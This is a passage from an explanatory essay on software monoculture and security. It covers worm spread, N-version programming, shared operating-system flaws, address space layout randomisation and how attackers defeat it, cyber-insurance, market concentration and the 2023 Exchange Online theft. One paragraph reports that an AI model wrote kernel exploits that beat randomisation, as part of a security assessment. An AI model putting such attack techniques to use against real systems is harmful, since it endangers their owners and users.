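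At first, the number of machines infected by Slammer doubled about every 8.5 seconds. If a cap had halved the number of vulnerable machines, the doubling time would have been about 17 seconds. Growing from one machine to the roughly 75,000 that Slammer infected takes about 16 doublings, or a little over two minutes at the original rate. Reaching half as many at the slower rate would take about 15 doublings, or a little over four minutes. The real outbreak slowed as it clogged the network and ran out of machines to infect, but no administrator could have used the extra two minutes. The cap would still have helped by sparing half the machines and roughly halving the traffic, although the remaining traffic would have been a serious nuisance.

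The cap can do much more against a slow worm. As with Geer's threshold, the effect depends on how many others each infected machine infects. If that number is 1.5, halving the vulnerable population reduces it to 0.75 and the outbreak dies out. If it is 3, the standard equation for epidemics predicts that the worm will eventually reach 94 percent of the vulnerable machines. Halving the population reduces the number to 1.5, and the worm then reaches 58 percent of the remaining vulnerable machines, or 29 percent of the original total. But random scanning can produce much larger numbers. If 75,000 machines were vulnerable, an infected machine that tried 1,000 addresses a second for an hour would infect about 63 others. If the cap halved the vulnerable population, it would infect about 31, which is still enough for the worm to reach nearly every vulnerable machine.

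Splitting computers between two systems gives no protection against a worm that carries an exploit for both, since it can infect as many machines as before and spreads just as fast. The worm's writer needs a second exploit, which is easy to obtain if the flaw is public and many owners haven't patched it. Writing the worm is much harder if both flaws have to be unknown.

The alternative system might also be less safe at 50 percent than it was as a minority product. In his Network World column *Just how is this news?*, Bradner (2004) accepted that ten operating systems with no common code would leave only about a tenth of an organisation exposed to any one flaw. But he thought it would be nearly impossible to find more than three suitable systems for personal computers, and that moving many people to an alternative would make it a more attractive target. As a Mac user, he admitted that he would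 selfishly like Apple to have 15 to 20 percent of the market, enough to keep it in business but not enough to interest attackers. If he was right, a policy that evens out the market would remove the part of a minority system's safety that comes from its small market share.

### The 43 percent threshold

According to an attendee's notes, when Geer was asked in Boston how he would promote diversity, he said that system-wide failures become much more likely once one system has more than 50 percent of the whole, "or possibly, 43%". The notes don't include a source, but he probably took the second figure from *A Predator Prey Approach to Diversity Based Defenses in Heterogeneous Networks*, by Gorman, Kulkarni and colleagues, because 43 is an unusual number to reach independently. Gorman had brought the paper to the network operators' attention five months earlier.

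Gorman and his colleagues simulated a scale-free network of 12,000 nodes, in which a few nodes had many connections and most had very few. They made 1 percent of the nodes, chosen at random, susceptible to an attack, let it spread among them, and counted how many nodes ended up disconnected. They then repeated this in steps of 1 percentage point up to 100 percent. The number of disconnected nodes rose steadily until 43 percent, where it jumped sharply. When they chose the best-connected nodes first instead of choosing at random, the jump came at about 17 percent.

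Gorman and colleagues warned against treating these as hard numbers, because other networks, attacks and flaws could give very different results. The numbers are also hard to apply to Windows. The simulation measures how many nodes lose their connections when others fail, which makes sense for routers because they carry other people's traffic. An ordinary desktop computer doesn't, so its failure disconnects nobody else. The findings are therefore less relevant to Microsoft than to Cisco, which had 86 percent of the router market by a figure Gorman quoted. The gap between 43 and 17 percent does suggest that a single market-wide cap is too crude, because a product with a small share can be dangerous if it runs the machines that everything else connects through.

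### Do separately written programs fail separately?

All these calculations depend on how often different products have the same flaws. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (2013) criticized most published claims about diversity for resting on common sense and intuition. But safety researchers had been testing one of the main assumptions since the 1980s.

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voting system takes the majority answer. Engineers had already used two versions in safety equipment. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their results differed by too much. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if two programs disagreed. These designs cause more stoppages but leave fewer errors undetected, and they fail dangerously only when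 both programs make the same mistake.

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote their own version of a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, and they used a different set for each one so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a separately written program that had already been through several million.

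Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more should have failed together on about 127 of the million tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, nearly ten times as many, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs of programs tended to fail on the same tests even though they were written on opposite sides of the country. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and a particular Irvine program failed all of those too. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been about a third of one test. The correlation for that pair works out to 0.59, so the value of 0.5 used above is plausible for an unlucky choice of two products.

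Knight and Leveson traced some of the shared faults to gaps in knowledge. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. This may be because some parts of the problem were harder for everyone, or because ordinary testing had removed the individual slips and left the common misconceptions.

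Diversity still improved reliability. The average program failed on 702 tests in a million. In a random set of three of the 27 programs, at least two fail on the same test about 37 times in a million on average, so a majority vote is about 19 times as reliable as a single program. If the programs had failed independently, it would have been more than 600 times as reliable. An engineer who assumed independence would greatly overestimate the benefit, but a 19-fold improvement might still be worth paying for.

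The programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for other applications. The experiment also measured only accidental failures. Random tests seldom trigger a rare shared fault, but an attacker searches for one and can exploit it repeatedly, so a voting system will usually do worse against an attacker than the 19-fold figure suggests.

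Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, compared coincident failures in their own project with those in a NASA project at four universities, and still described the correlation of faults as a matter of debate. The high cost of writing each version limited further work. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again, now that language models write programs cheaply. These versions are useful only to the extent that they don't share the same faults.

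### Flaws shared between operating systems

Operating systems are much larger than the students' programs, and their makers often copy code from each other. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, examined how many flaws they share. They took the reports for 11 server operating systems in the US National Vulnerability Database from 1994 to 2011, removed doubtful and duplicate entries, and were left with 2,270 distinct flaws. Then they counted how many affected each pair of systems:

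| Pair | Flaws in the first | Flaws in the second | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Server 2003 and Windows Server 2008 | 560 | 334 | 282 |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 213 | 444 | 66 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD (related Unix systems) | 153 | 279 | 57 |
| Solaris and Red Hat | 426 | 444 | 17 |
| Red Hat and Windows Server 2003 | 444 | 560 | 2 |
| Debian and Windows Server 2008 | 213 | 334 | 0 |

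Products from different families shared almost no known flaws. Within a family, the overlap could be very large. For example, 84 percent of the known flaws in Windows Server 2008 were also in its predecessor. A company that divided its servers between those two versions would have gained little protection, while one that used Windows Server 2008 and Debian would have had no known flaw common to both. A cap on market share should therefore treat closely related versions as one product, which would require a regulator to look at their code or their record of flaws.

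The overlap shrank further when Garcia and colleagues counted only the flaws that an attacker could exploit over the network on a server without extra applications. Windows Server 2003 and 2008 then shared 40 flaws instead of 282, and Debian and Red Hat shared 13 instead of 66.

Only one flaw on such servers affected as many as six systems, three versions of Windows and three Unix systems. It let an attacker tie up a machine by abusing TCP. Another flaw, which let attackers forge the answers that translate Internet names into addresses, affected three versions of Linux and two of Windows. Both flaws involved the kind of shared protocol that Geer did not want to call a monoculture, and a mixture of operating systems gave no protection against either.

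The study extended the team's earlier paper, *OS diversity for intrusion tolerance* (2011), so the two are not independent evidence. Other evidence the team cites is mixed. A study of four database products found only a few bugs that affected more than one product, and none that made more than two fail. But a researcher named Rajnovic found that 21 percent of 2,356 vulnerability notes issued by US-CERT between 2000 and 2010 affected more than one vendor. Those notes covered applications and other components as well as operating systems, and two vendors may sell the same component. Heartbleed, a flaw in a component used by many vendors, became public a little over two years after the period covered by the operating system study. An organisation that runs Windows and Linux but uses the same browser or encryption library on both is more exposed than the table suggests.

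When two systems share few flaws, one exploit will seldom work on both, but an attacker may have a separate exploit for each. Debian and Windows Server 2008 had no known flaws in common, but they had 547 between them, and an attacker who could exploit one from each list could break both systems. Garcia and colleagues replied that if an attacker needs several unknown flaws at once, somebody may find and patch the first before he finds the last. That is a good reason to expect *p*² to be much smaller than *p* for most attackers, but a well-funded agency can keep a stock of exploits and replace those that stop working.

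The systems that Garcia and colleagues had in mind would use more than two products. An intrusion-tolerant service runs copies on several servers that check each other's answers, and it usually needs more than two thirds of them to be sound to keep giving correct answers. The smallest such system has four servers and still works if one is compromised. If all four run different, independent products and each has a 20 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least two are compromised is 18 percent, only slightly less than the 20 percent risk of running one product on all four. If each has a 2 percent chance, the risk is 0.23 percent, about a ninth of the risk with a single product.

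## Artificial diversity: randomising copies of one program

A second product is expensive to run, and it protects an organisation only to the extent that its flaws differ from those of the first. Artificial diversity is meant to provide this protection with one product. Everyone runs the same program, with the same configuration and patches, but a tool randomly changes details of each copy that an attacker has to know and users never notice.

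### The 1997 proposal and the 2003 grant

In *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (1997), Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley argued that computers are more alike than they need to be. A programming language defines what a program must do but leaves many details open, such as where in memory to put a variable. Manufacturers settle these details the same way in every copy, so an attack developed on one machine works on thousands of others. Forrest and her colleagues wanted to choose such details at random, a principle they called "avoid unnecessary consistency". They reasoned that if attackers had to tailor every intrusion to a particular machine, only sites with valuable information would be worth the effort.

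They suggested varying the order of instructions, the names of system files and much else, but tested only one idea. They altered a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, so that it added a random amount of padding to the larger blocks of memory that a program sets aside for temporary data. The padding ranged from 8 to 64 bytes in steps of 8. It stopped a published buffer overflow attack on a Linux printing program, and two test programs ran at practically the same speed as before. But with only eight possible amounts, an attacker who knew about the padding could have guessed the amount for any one block about one time in eight.

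Geer wrote in *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope* that Forrest was probably the first to use the word "monoculture", at the 1997 workshop where she presented this work. The published paper doesn't contain the word, so she may have used it only in her talk.

On 25 November 2003, the National Science Foundation announced a $750,000 grant to study monoculture, shared by Mike Reiter's and Forrest's universities. The universities had proposed the study almost a year earlier, according to OODA Loop's *U.S. funds study of tech monocultures*, so the grant was not a response to the report on Microsoft. The grant record for the New Mexico share, *Automated and Adaptive Diversity for Improving Computer System Security* (Forrest, 2003), gives a budget starting on 15 August, nearly six weeks before the report appeared. Geer was wrong about the grant's size and timing when he told Messmer that the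 foundation had awarded Reiter a "multi-million" grant three weeks after Geer was "shot for saying the emperor has no clothes". The announcement came two months after he was fired.

Dawn Song worked on the project with Reiter at Carnegie Mellon University. She said in Newswise's *Taking Cues from Mother Nature to Foil Cyber Attacks* that automatic changes might not make an individual computer harder to attack but should make the whole population of computers more resilient.

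### Random positions in memory

The most successful form of artificial diversity is address space layout randomisation (ASLR). A running program's code, shared libraries and working data occupy different ranges of numbered memory addresses. To exploit a buffer overflow, an attacker usually has to know the address of some piece of code or data. If the addresses are the same in every copy of the program, he can look them up in his own. Under ASLR, the operating system loads the parts at unpredictable addresses, so an attack that relies on fixed addresses sends the program to the wrong place and usually crashes it.

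Randomising a program as it loads leaves the file on disk unchanged, so one patch still fits every copy. A compiler that varied each copy would give every customer a different file to patch and debug. Forrest and colleagues had expected changes at loading to take less work for this reason.

The strength of the protection depends on the number of random bits. If the system chooses among 2ᵏ equally likely positions, it uses *k* bits, and each guess has one chance in 2ᵏ of being right. Suppose an attacker makes a single guess at each of 10,000 machines that all have the same flaw:

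| Random bits | Possible positions | Machines broken into, on average | Chance of breaking into at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 100 percent |
| 3 | 8 | 1,250 | Practically 100 percent |
| 16 | 65,536 | 0.15 | 14 percent |
| 19 | 524,288 | 0.02 | 1.9 percent |
| 28 | 268 million | 0.00004 | 0.004 percent |

Three bits of randomness, as many as Forrest's padding had, would keep the attacker out of seven machines in eight. Song described this kind of protection, but it is useless for a secret that the attacker can reach from any of the 10,000 machines, because he needs to break into only one. Even sixteen bits would leave him one chance in seven of getting the secret.

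The random positions on two machines are also independent of each other if the random numbers are good and nothing reveals them. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately but tended to make the same mistakes, so their programs did not fail independently.

Six random bits could stop the worm in the earlier example of a cap on market share, where each infected machine infected about 63 others. They would divide that number by 64, bringing it just below one, and the outbreak would die out. This assumes that the worm moves on to another random network address after a wrong guess. If the program restarts after each crash, a worm that keeps guessing on the same machine needs only about 64 attempts to infect it.

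Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* that attackers could defeat ASLR on 32-bit computers by repeated guessing, because too few bits of each address were random. ASLR was then available for Linux and OpenBSD. Their attack took an average of 216 seconds to compromise a protected machine. Operating systems move memory in whole pages, typically of 4 kilobytes, so the last 12 bits of an address can't be random. At most 20 bits of a 32-bit address can therefore be randomised, and in practice systems randomised fewer.

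Computers with 64-bit addresses have far more room for randomisation. According to *The Illusion of Randomness* (2024), an ordinary program can use 47 bits of the address, which leaves a theoretical maximum of 35 random bits on an Intel machine and 33 on an Apple M1, whose pages are larger. Each extra bit doubles the expected number of guesses. At the same rate of guessing, ten more bits would turn 216 seconds into two and a half days, and twenty more would turn them into seven years. The service would keep crashing throughout that time, so somebody would probably notice.

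Instruction set randomisation applies the same idea to a program's machine instructions. The system scrambles them with a secret key and unscrambles them just before they run, which turns code injected by an attacker into nonsense. According to Schneider's report on the Air Force workshop, this is of limited use against an attacker who is already on the machine. It also does little against an attack that reuses the program's own instructions.

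### Birman and Schneider's recommendation

The workshop advised the Air Force to combine a uniform desktop with artificial diversity. In their 2009 article, Birman and Schneider called the combination "a very sensible defense". They argued that once a uniform set-up has made attackers switch from configuration mistakes to errors in the shared software, randomisation makes many of those errors harder to exploit. An organisation would keep the low administration costs that Microsoft's defenders wanted while losing some of the sameness that worried Geer.

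Microsoft had already announced in March 2006 that Windows Vista would include ASLR. Geer told eWeek that in under three years the idea had gone "from something you can get fired for" to a Microsoft product plan. His claim of "total vindication" was too strong. Microsoft had accepted that identical copies are dangerous, but randomising Vista's memory layout did nothing about lock-in or market share, the report's other complaints. It also gave Microsoft a good answer to the proposed cap, since a single supplier could now provide some of the missing diversity itself.

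Participants in Birman and Schneider's workshop acknowledged that randomisation offers only a probability of stopping an attack, and that it usually does so by crashing the program. One speaker said the attack typically stops after two to four instructions. For a bank protecting its customers' data, a crash is much better than a theft. But participants pointed out that the Air Force needs its systems to be available in combat, where a failed break-in that stops a computer may be as harmful as a successful one. In the worm example above, the worm would crash about 62 machines for every one it infected. A mixture of products keeps more machines available, because an exploit for Windows usually leaves a Linux server running.

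Many flaws also have nothing to do with positions in memory. A weak password works as well on a randomised machine, and a program that fails to check whether a user is allowed to read a file will fail wherever its code is loaded. Forrest and colleagues had warned in 1997 that many holes are of this kind, created while a program runs exactly as its language specifies. Randomising both a server and a desktop doesn't help if the desktop is compromised and the server trusts it too far. The workshop added that its techniques did not handle interpreted languages, in which another program reads and runs the code. Randomisation gave little protection even against Heartbleed, which was a memory error, because the attacker didn't need to know any addresses.

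*N-Variant Systems* points out that memory rearrangement and instruction set randomisation still depend on the attacker not knowing the random choices. Another flaw in the program could reveal them, and since every copy probably has that flaw, an attacker could use it to learn each machine's layout without guessing. The workshop noted that even the record left by a crash might reveal these choices.

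A defender can run two or more variants of a program side by side on the same input and stop them if they behave differently. If no single attack works on all the variants, the attacker gains nothing by knowing how they differ. The defender needs enough computing power to run everything at least twice.

### Use today and remaining value

Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) is now standard on Windows, Linux, macOS and Android, though none uses all the bits a 64-bit address allows. *LIPPEN* (2026), a proposal for protecting memory addresses with encryption, estimates that ordinary ASLR provides 19 to 28 bits of randomness. *Cybersecurity through Entropy Injection* (2025), a preprint, gives 28 bits for the position of shared libraries on Linux, 19 on Windows 10 and 16 on macOS. These figures deserve some caution, but they fit the measurements in *The Illusion of Randomness*, which found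 that Linux randomised robustly while Windows 11 and macOS often randomised program code and libraries inadequately.

Windows and macOS also choose some positions only when the computer starts, so an attacker who can already run one program there can use it to find where the libraries are in another. Even on Linux, library positions have been much less random since version 5.18 of the kernel, because of a change that made memory management faster. This kind of loss is easy to overlook because users notice a slow computer sooner than they notice reduced randomness.

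Some newer systems lack all or part of this protection. Unikernels, used mostly in cloud data centres, package a single application with only the operating-system code it needs. They often omit ASLR, as Wollman and Hastings (2026) note in *Hardening the OSv Unikernel with Efficient Address Randomization*. Every copy of one unikernel, OSv, had nearly the same layout, and they randomised the main parts with small changes to the code. According to the security company Aviatrix, Google researchers disclosed in November 2025 that Pixel phone models did not randomise certain kernel addresses. Anyone who can copy a cloud image or buy a phone can study such fixed positions in advance, as attackers once did with Windows XP.

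Where the protection is complete, it works well against simple attacks. *HAVE* (2026) describes tests of two kinds of flaw under increasing levels of protection. Attacks using a plain buffer overflow succeeded every time at the lowest level and never in 100 attempts at the highest, though the true success rate could still be as high as about 4 percent. The highest level combined randomisation with other defences, so the improvement can't be attributed to randomisation alone. The second flaw also let the attacker read addresses out of the program, and attacks using it still succeeded about a third of the time at the highest level.

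Even without a flaw in the program, timing can leak how a copy was randomised, because code in different places or of different shapes takes slightly different times to run. *ε-Indistinguishability In Moving Target Defense* (2026) cites work by Okhravi and others in which one timing measurement narrowed 45 percent of the varied functions down to about ten candidates each. Ten candidates amount to little more than three bits of randomness, roughly what Forrest had in 1997.

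Her more ambitious idea, to vary the instructions themselves in every copy, is still rarely used. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) attributes this partly to a shortage of compiler expertise and partly to the difficulty of balancing security against speed and compatibility. It suggests that AI agents could produce the variants and decide when to switch between them. Language models can also write many new versions of a whole program, but *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) found that this does not remove the old problem of correlated failures.

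AI also helps the attacker. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that Anthropic's model wrote Linux exploits that overcame kernel randomisation and gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. One took less than a day and cost under $2,000. They add in a footnote that compiling the kernel with different settings would probably break these particular exploits, which is what Forrest's varied copies were meant to do. How much that helps depends on what it costs to adapt an exploit to each copy. Even $200 a machine would make an epidemic among millions of home computers prohibitively expensive, but it would hardly deter a thief targeting one bank.

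## Who bears the cost of shared risk

An organisation that adds a second operating system pays the whole cost, but some of the benefit goes to other organisations and users, because fewer of its machines can pass on the most common worms. In a February 2004 blog post, also called *Monoculture*, Edward Felten asked whether buyers left to themselves would choose the right amount of diversity.

### What buyers leave out

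Felten called the extra risk of using a popular product its "monoculture penalty". Popular products attract more attackers, and infections spread through them faster. Buyers who worry about the penalty can choose something rarer, and if enough did, no monoculture would form. But popular products are also more valuable because people want software that works with everyone else's. Felten thought a monoculture might therefore be efficient if the benefits of compatibility outweighed the harm from attacks.

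His main doubt concerned harm to others. A buyer choosing a popular product considers the penalty he will suffer himself, but has no reason to consider that his choice also raises the penalty for its other users. Those users have no practical way to pay him to choose something different. Economists call this side effect an externality, and it makes buyers too eager to adopt the popular product.

Suppose ten firms each use a different system, and a firm saves $100,000 a year by switching to a common one. Each switch also raises every firm's expected losses by $15,000 a year, because infected machines flood the network the firms share.

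| Firms using the common system | Yearly result for each user | Yearly result for each other firm | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | +$85,000 | −$15,000 | −$50,000 |
| 5 | +$25,000 | −$75,000 | −$250,000 |
| 9 | −$35,000 | −$135,000 | −$450,000 |
| 10 | −$50,000 | – | −$500,000 |

A firm is $85,000 better off if it switches, whatever the others do. So all ten switch, and each ends up $50,000 worse off than if none had switched.

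The result is milder if attacks harm only the users of the common system, which is the case Felten described. Firms then stop switching after the sixth, because a seventh would save $100,000 but lose $105,000 to attacks. The six users gain $10,000 each, or $60,000 in total. If only three firms had switched, they would have gained $165,000 between them. The firms miss most of the possible benefit of standardising, but nobody is worse off than before.

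Compatibility can reverse the first result. If each of the ten firms also gains $10,000 a year for every other firm whose files it can now open, universal standardisation leaves each of them $40,000 better off. A new user can help existing users as well as harm them, so the externality alone doesn't show that the market has chosen too little diversity. *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, calls it a "colossal error" to infer a market failure from an externality, and warns that naive regulation could do more harm than good.

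Felten left the question open and suggested that an economist model it. He added that a monopolist may behave less efficiently than competing firms would, and that compatibility may be possible without the full security penalty. Randomising copies of the same program later made this possible to some extent. The data needed to settle the question are still scarce. Lawfare quotes Harry Coker, then the US national cyber director, complaining that there was little good understanding of the gap between the risks businesses have their own reasons to reduce and the risks society needs them to reduce.

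### Isolation and liability

Even if buyers choose too little software diversity, a government might have cheaper remedies than making them diversify. Picker (2004) argued in *Cyber Security* that critical systems should instead be cut off from the public network, which he called autarky. Randal Picker, a law professor at the University of Chicago, received part of his research support from Microsoft and Verizon through a university programme.

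Picker compared ten connected computers running ten different operating systems with ten isolated computers all running Windows. Either arrangement can stop one infection from disabling all ten machines, but adding an operating system and all the applications it needs is far more expensive than adding a computer. Picker also pointed out that variety does not guarantee a substitute. If one law school uses only Windows and another only Macs, a Windows worm stops all work at the first, and the second can replace it only if it does the same work. An organisation that no other can replace would need to run a variety of systems itself.

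John Quarterman, who co-wrote the 2003 report, had earlier compared Windows to the American cotton crop, which the boll weevil attacked. Picker found that between 1892 and 1922, while the weevil crossed the cotton belt, the harvested area grew from 18.9 million to 31.4 million acres. Growers switched to varieties that bloomed earlier and moved production to drier places. Picker concluded that the important question was how quickly people could adapt, and whether they needed the alternatives in advance. The weevil took thirty years to cross the cotton belt, but the Slammer worm reached most of its victims within minutes, so for computers a second system has to be running before such a worm arrives.

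Isolation works against fast worms if it is complete. Picker noted that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already had rules for separating safety computers from other networks. But many essential industries were moving their control systems onto the Internet, because they wanted the data and could avoid paying for private lines. In 2003, Slammer reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, which was already shut down, through a contractor's connection that bypassed the firewall. The worm disabled a safety display for several hours. Picker also acknowledged that isolation suits only some systems. Amazon's servers and a government's e-mail both have to stay connected. Customers could buy books elsewhere if Amazon were down for a month, but a government's e-mail is much harder to replace.

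Picker was more doubtful about liability, another of the 2003 report's proposals. In his example, a program costs $50 to write and nothing to copy. Nine customers value it at $200 each and lose nothing to hackers. A tenth values it at $20 but would lose $50. Without liability, the tenth customer does not buy, and the net benefit is $1,750. If the maker has to cover hacking losses, the tenth customer buys too, and the net benefit falls to $1,720. Liability would give the maker a reason to remove the flaw, and if that cost $10, the net benefit would rise to $1,760. But the maker would be willing to spend up to $50 on a fix that is worth only $20 to society. Picker preferred voluntary warranties, which a maker could offer to some customers.

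Picker's example leaves out the problem that opens his paper, home computers that hackers take over and use to send spam or attack websites, often at no cost to the owner. Suppose the $50 loss falls on strangers instead of the tenth customer. That customer now buys the program even without liability, since the damage costs him nothing, and the net benefit is $1,720. With liability, the maker spends $10 to remove the flaw, and the net benefit is $1,760. Liability is therefore more attractive for the kind of harm Felten described. In practice, Picker expected that a court would find it difficult to divide the blame among the maker, the hacker and a user who clicked on something he should not have.

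### What an insurer can pool

Insurance could make firms pay for their exposure without a trial. An insurer might charge less to a firm that runs an uncommon system, as it does for a house with a fire alarm. But shared flaws undermine the way insurers normally make money.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. It pays out an average of $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, a reserve of $20 million will be too small in fewer than one year in 500. If all the firms have the same flaw and always fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is still $10 million, but the insurer needs fifty times the reserve. It has to charge for holding that money or exclude attacks on the shared flaw from the policy.

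Bohme and Kataria (2006), in *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, distinguished two kinds of correlation. Internal correlation is the tendency of machines within one firm to fail together, and it affects whether the firm wants insurance. Global correlation is the tendency of different firms to fail together, and it affects the premium an insurer has to charge. A dishonest employee can damage many of his employer's machines but seldom anyone else's, so internal correlation is high and global correlation is low. This risk is well suited to insurance because the firm cannot easily absorb the loss, while the insurer can spread it over many clients. A Windows worm can produce high correlation of both kinds, which makes firms want insurance but also raises the premium insurers have to charge.

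Earlier writers had mostly assumed that these correlations existed, but Böhme and Kataria estimated them from attacks on honeypots, decoy computers that researchers leave on the Internet for attackers to find. They then used simulations to find the combinations under which an insurance market could exist. *On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) extended the discussion to technical and management choices that change the correlations, such as a firm's choice of software. Adding a second operating system can lower the correlation inside the firm and also make the firm a less typical client.

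Repairs also take longer when a firm's machines fail together. Suppose a firm's technicians can repair ten machines a day, and 100 machines fail during the year. If the failures are spread out, each machine is out of use for a day at most, and the firm loses no more than 100 machine-days. If all 100 fail on the same morning, the last ten aren't repaired until the tenth day, and the firm loses 550 machine-days. Unlike the harm to strangers, this loss falls on the firm that chose the software, so a well-run firm already has a reason to consider some diversity.

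An insurer sets a client's premium by the claims it expects from that client. Anyone the client infects usually claims from somebody else, so the premium usually leaves out that harm. Zhao, Xue and Whinston (2013), in *Managing Interdependent Information Security Risks*, found that insurance was ineffective at correcting the poor investment in security that this interdependence causes. They also examined two alternatives, in which firms either pool their risks or hand their security to a specialist company. A specialist that protects many firms has some reason to prevent infections from spreading between them, but it also becomes another system that they all share.

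### Market concentration

Many organisations now share such a system because they rent computing, e-mail or security services from a few large companies. *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020) examines how this affects the chance that an organisation is attacked, the chance that the attack succeeds, and the damage if it does.

They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000, and anything above 2,500 counts as very concentrated. The cap Geer proposed in 2003 was not very strict by this measure, since two operating systems with half the market each would score 5,000.

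Large targets attract more attacks, which spares small ones. In a formal model that the three authors cite, if the Mac is as easy to attack as Windows, attackers ignore it until it has about a sixth of the market. Bradner's guess that Apple could safely have 15 to 20 percent was close to that threshold.

A large provider may also defend itself better than a small firm can. In their example, a small firm repels 75 percent of attacks and a large provider 99.9 percent. If the small firm would face one attack in a given period, it gains by moving to the provider as long as the provider faces no more than 287 in that period. Beyond that, the provider is more likely than the small firm to suffer at least one successful attack. The calculation treats attacks as independent, but good defenders and good attackers learn from each attempt. It also assumes that any successful attack on the provider harms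 every customer. When that is true, a customer that moves to the provider suffers failures less often but shares each one with thousands of others.

The evidence on damage is suggestive. A 2016 attack on Dyn, a company that translated Internet names into addresses, disrupted 69 companies, including Netflix and Twitter. According to figures that Geer and colleagues took from two security research firms, the median breach cost $77,200 when it affected one organisation and $999,500 when it affected several. The breaches in the second group affected about eight other organisations for each one where they began, so the cost per victim was only about 1.4 times as high. Most of the extra damage therefore came from having more victims, although Geer and colleagues called the increase out of proportion to the number of victims.

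Their evidence that concentration slows patching is weaker. In a sample of 300 organisations, large ones took 47 days longer than small ones to patch half of the flaws that nobody was yet exploiting. This finding concerns large customers and doesn't show that a dominant supplier is slow to fix its software. The authors described their cases as "not systematic" and chosen largely because the data were good. Comcast, the American cable company, funded the work with a grant.

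Competition between providers may not solve the problem either. Brolley, Cimon and Riordan (2020) modelled financial companies that hold clients' money and data while an attacker tries to break in. In the model, clients preferred several providers, while the providers preferred to merge into one. But competition reduced both fees and security spending, and could leave the system more vulnerable than a monopoly would. If that holds outside finance, a government that breaks up a dominant supplier may also need to set minimum security standards for the companies that replace it.

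By 2020 Geer's remedies had broadened. He and his co-authors suggested using government purchasing to prevent uniformity, with antitrust law as the extreme option, and tying insurance premiums to a firm's market share. They also recommended permanently disconnecting some critical infrastructure, as Picker had proposed sixteen years earlier.

### Government policy since 2003

Geer and colleagues told governments in their 2003 report that competition policy was now "entangled with security policy". One of their main proposals was to make Microsoft produce Office for other operating systems. The Justice Department had declined to require this in 2002, saying that it went "far beyond the violations found" in its case. Picker thought the measure would need a new law and might not work even then, because Office had long been available for the Mac and few people had switched.

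The US government could have capped Windows at 50 percent of its own computers without an antitrust case, since it decides what it buys. But Picker objected that the report "just asserted" the figure without any reason to think it would work. Federal policy instead moved towards uniformity in 2007, when agencies were ordered to use standard Windows settings. The order did not limit how much Windows they bought.

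Officials later accepted the economic premise that suppliers invest too little in security. The Biden administration's 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy stated that the market had failed and that regulation could help, which Lawfare described as a substantial departure from 25 years of presidential policy. But officials could accept this premise without accepting that customers should have more suppliers. The government's response to a theft later that year was based on the idea that suppliers invest too little.

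### The theft of officials' e-mail

In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese government read the e-mail of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. The victims included Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. All the e-mail accounts were on Exchange Online, which Microsoft runs on its own computers. The fullest account of the attack is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major incidents for the US government.

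When someone logs in to such a service, Microsoft issues a token, a piece of data that proves who the user is, and signs it with a secret key. The hackers had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 and had planned to retire in March 2021. With it, they could sign their own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but Microsoft's system also accepted it for organisations because of another flaw. Together, the key and the flaw gave access to practically any Exchange Online account in the world. When the Board reported in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

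This shared risk differed from that of a Windows worm, which spreads by infecting one copy of a program after another. Customers' own patches and firewalls could not have stopped a forged token that Microsoft accepted as genuine. By the measure of exposure used earlier, nearly all accounts were exposed. Microsoft's signing keys were the kind of unique target that Geer and colleagues had expected society to guard, and the company had not guarded them well enough.

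The State Department discovered the theft only because it paid extra for a premium licence. Microsoft gave only premium customers a log of who had opened which mailbox, and the department's staff had written an alert, called "Big Yellow Taxi", that used it. The department warned Microsoft on 16 June, and Microsoft's investigation then identified the 21 other organisations. One customer's spending on security had therefore helped many others that had paid nothing towards it. Felten's argument also applies to such benefits, since buyers who ignore benefits to others will buy too few logs.

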